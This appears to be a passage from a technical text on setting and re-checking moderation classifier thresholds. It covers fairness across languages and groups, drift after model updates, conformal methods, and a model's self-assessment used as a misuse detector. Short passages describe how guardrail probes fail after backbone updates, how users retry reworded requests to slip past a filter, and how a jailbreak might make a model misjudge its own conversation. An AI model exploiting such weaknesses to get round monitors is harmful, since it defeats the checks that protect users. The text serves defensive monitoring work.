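Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tuned the band of hate-speech classifier scores that sends a post to review. They wanted as little review as possible while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Tuning on 738 English posts gave thresholds of 0.031 and 0.80, which sent 13.4% of posts to review.

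They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested the same 3,017 posts in English, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil:

| Posts | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Sent to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil-English mixture | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The English results stayed within both limits. For the mixed posts, the share of harmless posts flagged went slightly over its limit and the review load more than doubled. About 27% of posts got a different decision in the mixed version than in English. About a third of the harmless posts that the system allowed in English went to review when mixed. A program generated the mixed posts and the researchers filtered them, so results on real mixed posts may differ.

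Sending a post to review whenever the decisions on its two versions differed cut wrongly flagged harmless posts to 4.6% and wrongly allowed hateful posts to 0.3%, but raised the review load to 35.5%. A real service would have to produce the second version, for example by translating every post, and the study doesn't account for that extra work. People who mix languages would also wait for a reviewer more often than people who write in English.

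A different band would probably have required less review than the chosen one, even for English. The search tried no upper threshold below 0.80, and at 0.80 the system flagged 7.3% of the harmless posts used for tuning, well under the 10% limit. Lowering that threshold would have let the system decide more posts automatically. When a search picks a value at the edge of its range, the operator should widen the range and search again.

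Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose the thresholds without any statistical guarantee, but the English results still held up. The band for legal clauses in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) held up less well. The error rate among its automatic decisions rose about sevenfold, from 0.17% on the tuning data to 1.2% on the test data. A second model's error rate rose from zero to about 3%.

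## Checking thresholds before and after release

Thresholds often do worse on new messages than on the data used to choose them, so an operator should test the final thresholds on fresh data before release. Testing has to continue after release because both the traffic and the classifier will change.

### The acceptance test

1. Collect labelled messages that nobody has used for training, for choosing thresholds or for comparing candidates. Recent messages are best, since they also show how far the traffic has moved since calibration.
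2. Run the whole system on them, including any second classifier and human review.
3. Report the error rate for every limit in the error budget, with a 95% interval.
4. Report it again for each category, language and user group.
5. Measure the any-category false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless traffic, and separately on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest.
6. Pass a limit only if the data show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within it.

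The highest-rank method flags almost exactly 1% of the invented service's harmless messages. The last step allows at most 83 flags on 10,000 fresh harmless messages, so a system with a true rate of 1% passes only about one time in 20. To pass four times in five, a system needs a true rate of about 0.76%, and lowering the rate that far causes roughly 90 more misses a day. With 100,000 messages, a true rate of 0.92% is low enough to pass that often. If the system fails, the next test needs fresh messages.

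Ten categories in five languages make 50 combinations, and two or three of their 95% intervals will exclude the true rate by chance. Many combinations will also have too few harmful examples. If a classifier misses two of 12 harmful examples, the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from 2% to 48%, so more messages of that kind should be labeled before the combination is passed or failed.

### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

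On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct.

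The new tool found about as much harmful content as the old one with 48% fewer flags, so nearly all the flags that disappeared must have been false. False alarms therefore fell by more than 48%, and by 64% if a quarter of the old flags were correct. That takes a better classifier, not just a higher threshold. The comparison doesn't show how much harmful content both tools miss.

Early partners supplied three more figures. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that share depends on what invideo bans people for. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, the only one of the three figures that shows how much the classifier misses.

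OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document on the classifier's training, tests and weaknesses. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first for a classifier of this kind, though ROOST has a stake in the classifier because it makes free moderation software that the classifier plugs into. The card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children, lists video as untested, and explains why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set.

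It also breaks the results down by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. An abusive image tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to be missed as one from another reported group.

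A classifier can meet a limit on its average miss rate even if it misses far more images in one group than in the rest. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of abusive images, and the classifier misses 38.7% of that group and 12% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 14.7%, which meets a limit of 15%, so conformal risk control would accept this threshold.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the test set may not resemble real cases, that OpenAI depends on third parties for its data, and that US racial categories don't measure what people look like. Sampling error could explain the gap only if the test used few images. Even with only 100 images, a detection rate of 61% would have a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 71%. Other developers don't publish model cards, so nobody can say whether their classifiers do better.

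### What thresholds for each group can repair

Suppose a tenth of the invented service's messages, harmful and harmless alike, are in a second language, in which harmful messages score 3 on average instead of 4. Harmless messages score the same in both languages. With a single score for all harm and a 5% limit on misses, the operator can use one threshold or two:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
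| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, main language | 2.164 | 2.355 |
| Threshold, second language | 2.164 | 1.355 |
| Harmful messages missed, main language | 3.3% | 5% |
| Harmful messages missed, second language | 20% | 5% |
| Harmless messages flagged, main language | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmless messages flagged, second language | 1.5% | 8.8% |

Separate thresholds for the two languages equalise the miss rates, but the classifier is worse in the second language, so the service now flags harmless messages in that language more than nine times as often.

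Now suppose that harmless messages in the second language also score one point lower. A threshold of 1.355 for that language then fixes the problem, with 5% misses and 0.9% false alarms, because the classifier still separates harmful from harmless messages equally well and only the scores have shifted. The operator can distinguish the two cases by comparing false-alarm rates under the single threshold. In the first case the rate is 1.5% in both languages, while in the second it is only 0.08% in the second language. The operator can't distinguish the cases from detection rates alone, such as 61.3% against 90.3%.

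A service also has to identify the group before it can apply that group's threshold. This is easy enough for language, but identifying the race of a child in a picture would require another classifier, which would make its own errors.

If the separation is worse for one group, better training data may help. OpenAI tried this when its text model gave unfairly high hate scores to sentences that mentioned certain groups. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which staff completed with a demographic group to make a hateful example, or with an object such as a black blanket to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 in an earlier version, and reduced the bias "to some degree". An operator can also easily add templates like these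 to an acceptance test, by putting different groups into the same harmless sentence and comparing the false-alarm rates.

### When the model changes

If a guard is a probe on the protected model's activations, updating that model changes the guard's scores even if the guard itself is unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on open models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They ran 18 tests across 16 updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets each.

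The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after a switch from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. The test where it fell involved a switch between two chat versions of Mistral-7B, and the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Most of the large increases came from replacing a base model with a chat model, which few operators would do under a running guard. In the nine tests that mostly compared versions of chat models, the rate doubled twice and halved once. That is still a third of them. (The two sets of tests also differed in input format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.)

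The usual measure of ranking hardly moved. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it exactly where it was. On the invented service, with all ten thresholds at 2.806, such a shift has these effects:

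| Scores after the update | Harmless messages flagged a day | Misses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 9,950 | 580 |
| All 1 higher | 133,800 | 71 |
| All 1 lower | 281 | 2,115 |

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. When Shire and Kim allowed for changes in both the mean and the spread of harmless scores, they accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. When they allowed only for changes in the mean, they did so in 73.0%.

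When scores shift, false-alarm rates change by a larger factor at strict thresholds. If normal scores rise by one standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes about five times as high, a rate of 1% nine times, and a rate of 0.1% eighteen times. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern: the rate doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 tests at a 1% target and in six at a 5% target. A service with ten categories needs strict thresholds, so an update is riskier for it than for a service with one category.

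The remedy is simple if the operator has kept the harmless messages from the calibration set:

1. Score them with the updated model before it goes live.
2. Count how many reach the old thresholds.
3. Choose new thresholds from the new scores, by the same method as before.

The operator doesn't need to label these messages, because they are already known to be harmless. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, the count in the second step detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on AUROC. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold again, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests.

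Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection if the new scores separate harmful from harmless prompts less well. In the worst case above, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The operator should rescore the stored harmful examples too.

Resetting a threshold to flag the same share of recent traffic as before works only if harm stays equally common. When the harmful share of Shire and Kim's traffic sample rose from 1% to 5%, most of the prompts above the threshold were harmful. The false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probes caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

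After an update, operators should separately measure false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as XSTest's safe prompts. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by about 17% on ordinary harmless prompts, but it rose to 2.2 times its previous level on XSTest's safe prompts. An operator who checked only the ordinary prompts would have approved the update.

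### When the messages change

Some of the earlier methods' guarantees survive a change in traffic better than others:

| What changes | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses | Limit on the false share of flags (Benjamini-Hochberg, rerun daily) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How common harm is | Holds | Holds within each category | Holds |
| How harmless users write | Breaks | Holds | Breaks |
| How harmful messages are worded | Holds | Breaks | Holds, but the service may catch less |

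The first row assumes that messages of each kind still look the same. Even then, the overall miss rate changes if a category that the classifier recognises badly becomes a larger part of the harm. The share of flags that are false can also change while the threshold stays fixed. If harm on the invented service became a tenth as common, precision at a threshold of 2.806 would fall from 31% to 4%. A limit on harm as a share of all traffic, like the one for phone agents, can be exceeded as soon as harm becomes more common.

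A new video game whose players constantly discuss killing each other could explain the second row. Family-wise limits, like the others, fail in this case because a p-value computed from old harmless messages is no longer valid for the new ones.

Users who adapt to the filter belong in the third row, but recalibration may not fix the problem for long, since they can adapt again. At a threshold of 2.806 the service misses 11.6% of harmful messages, but that rate is measured on single messages and doesn't account for users who retry. If a user keeps rewording a blocked request, and each version gets an independent score, the user has a 71% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

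### Weighted and online conformal methods

Weighted conformal methods adjust for a known change in the mix of messages. Each calibration example i gets a weight w_i, which is how common messages like it are now divided by how common they were in the calibration set. Conformal risk control then picks the lowest dial setting λ for which

(w_1 L_1(λ) + … + w_n L_n(λ) + wB) / (w_1 + … + w_n + w) ≤ α,

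where w is the weight of the new message. The setting varies slightly with w, but the operator can use the largest possible weight for everyone and err on the side of caution.

In the earlier example of a service with two languages, a single threshold of 2.164 missed 5% of harmful messages. If the second language grows from a tenth of harmful messages to half, that threshold misses 11.7%. To correct for the change, examples in the second language get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56. With enough examples, this lowers the threshold to about 1.66, where the miss rate is 5% again. The weighting makes the estimate less certain, because 400 weighted examples give only about as much precision as 144 unweighted ones.

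This method works only if the weights are right and the harmful messages in each language still resemble those in the calibration set. It can't assign a weight to a kind of message that never appeared in that set, so it doesn't help with new slang or a new jailbreak.

Online conformal methods make no assumption about the messages and correct the thresholds after each verdict. Let q be the share of harmless calibration messages that each category flags. After the t-th harmful message,

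q_(t+1) = q_t + γ(miss_t − α),

where miss_t is 1 if the message got through and 0 if not, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 5% and γ at 0.001, a miss raises q by 0.095 percentage points and a catch lowers it by 0.005, so 19 catches cancel one miss.

Adding up the steps over T harmful messages gives

average miss rate − α = (q_end − q_start) / (γT).

The dial q can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the service flags nothing, so every harmful message is a miss and q rises, while at 1 it flags everything and q falls. The right side therefore shrinks as T grows, whatever the senders do. After 100,000 harmful messages, or 20 days on the invented service, the average miss rate is within about one percentage point of 5%.

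This guarantee holds only on average over time, so the service can miss half the harmful messages one day and make up for it by flagging far too many messages the next. The method also puts no limit on false alarms. If a few determined people send harmful messages that the classifier can't recognise, they will drive q up, and more harmless messages will be flagged. The method also needs a verdict on every harmful message, including those that nobody flagged.

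### Misses that nobody reviews

Most services review only the messages they flag, so they have no labels for the rest. Under the online rule above, every harmful message that reviewers confirmed would therefore count as a catch and lower q a little, and the thresholds would rise until the service flagged almost nothing. Retraining only on reviewed messages has a similar weakness, because the new classifier never learns from the harmful messages the old one missed.

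Labels also come late. Appeals and user reports can take days or weeks, and many victims never report anything. The number of flags is available immediately, without labels. In the example of the shifted scores, the daily count would jump from about 14,400 to 138,700, or drop to 3,200, and somebody would notice the change.

A change in the wording of harmful messages is much harder to notice. Compare two things that might happen to the invented service with thresholds at 2.806. In one, half the harm disappears. In the other, half the harmful messages adopt a wording that the classifier scores like harmless text:

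| | Before | Half the harm disappears | Half the harm changes its wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages flagged a day | 14,370 | 12,185 | 12,185 |
| Precision | 31% | 18% | 18% |
| Misses a day | 580 | 290 | 2,765 |
| Misses in 10,000 random unflagged messages | 6 | 3 | 28 |

Only the last row of the table distinguishes the two cases, which look the same in the review queue. A manager who relied on the queue alone could report that harm had halved. To get the figures for the last row, the operator draws unflagged messages at random and has people label them without seeing the scores. At 100 messages an hour, one reviewer needs 12.5 eight-hour days to label 10,000 messages.

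The estimate is rough, since six misses in the sample imply roughly 200 to 1,300 a day, and 28 imply roughly 1,800 to 4,000. This is precise enough to detect a large change in total misses, but not a large change in a rare category. Sampling more heavily among high-scoring messages is usually more efficient, but messages with new wording may score very low, and such a sample would include few of them. Part of every audit should therefore sample messages regardless of score.

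### A second detector

A different detector can find harmful conversations in the unflagged traffic more efficiently than random sampling. Anthropic uses Claude as this detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

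On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it performed equally well on the invented service's unflagged messages, it would catch about 450 of the 580 daily misses and raise 9,850 false alarms. Reviewers who read the same number of randomly chosen unflagged messages would find six misses.

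The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, though, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Some of the false alarms may also be cases where self-assessment was right. A jailbreak that gets the model to help with a harmful request might also get it to rate the conversation as harmless. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped them improve their other classifiers.

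With two detectors, an operator can also estimate the total number of harmful messages, using a method biologists use to count animals. If the first detector catches a harmful messages, the second catches b, and m are caught by both, the estimated total is ab/m. This assumes that the detectors miss messages independently. Suppose that 500 of the invented service's 5,000 harmful messages use a wording that neither detector catches. Of the other 4,500, the first catches 4,420 and the second 3,900, with independent misses. The overlap is then about 3,831 and the estimate is 4,500, so the operator would conclude that the first detector misses 80 messages a day when it misses 580. A random audit of 10,000 messages that the first detector did not flag would find about six misses, compared with about one if the estimate were correct.
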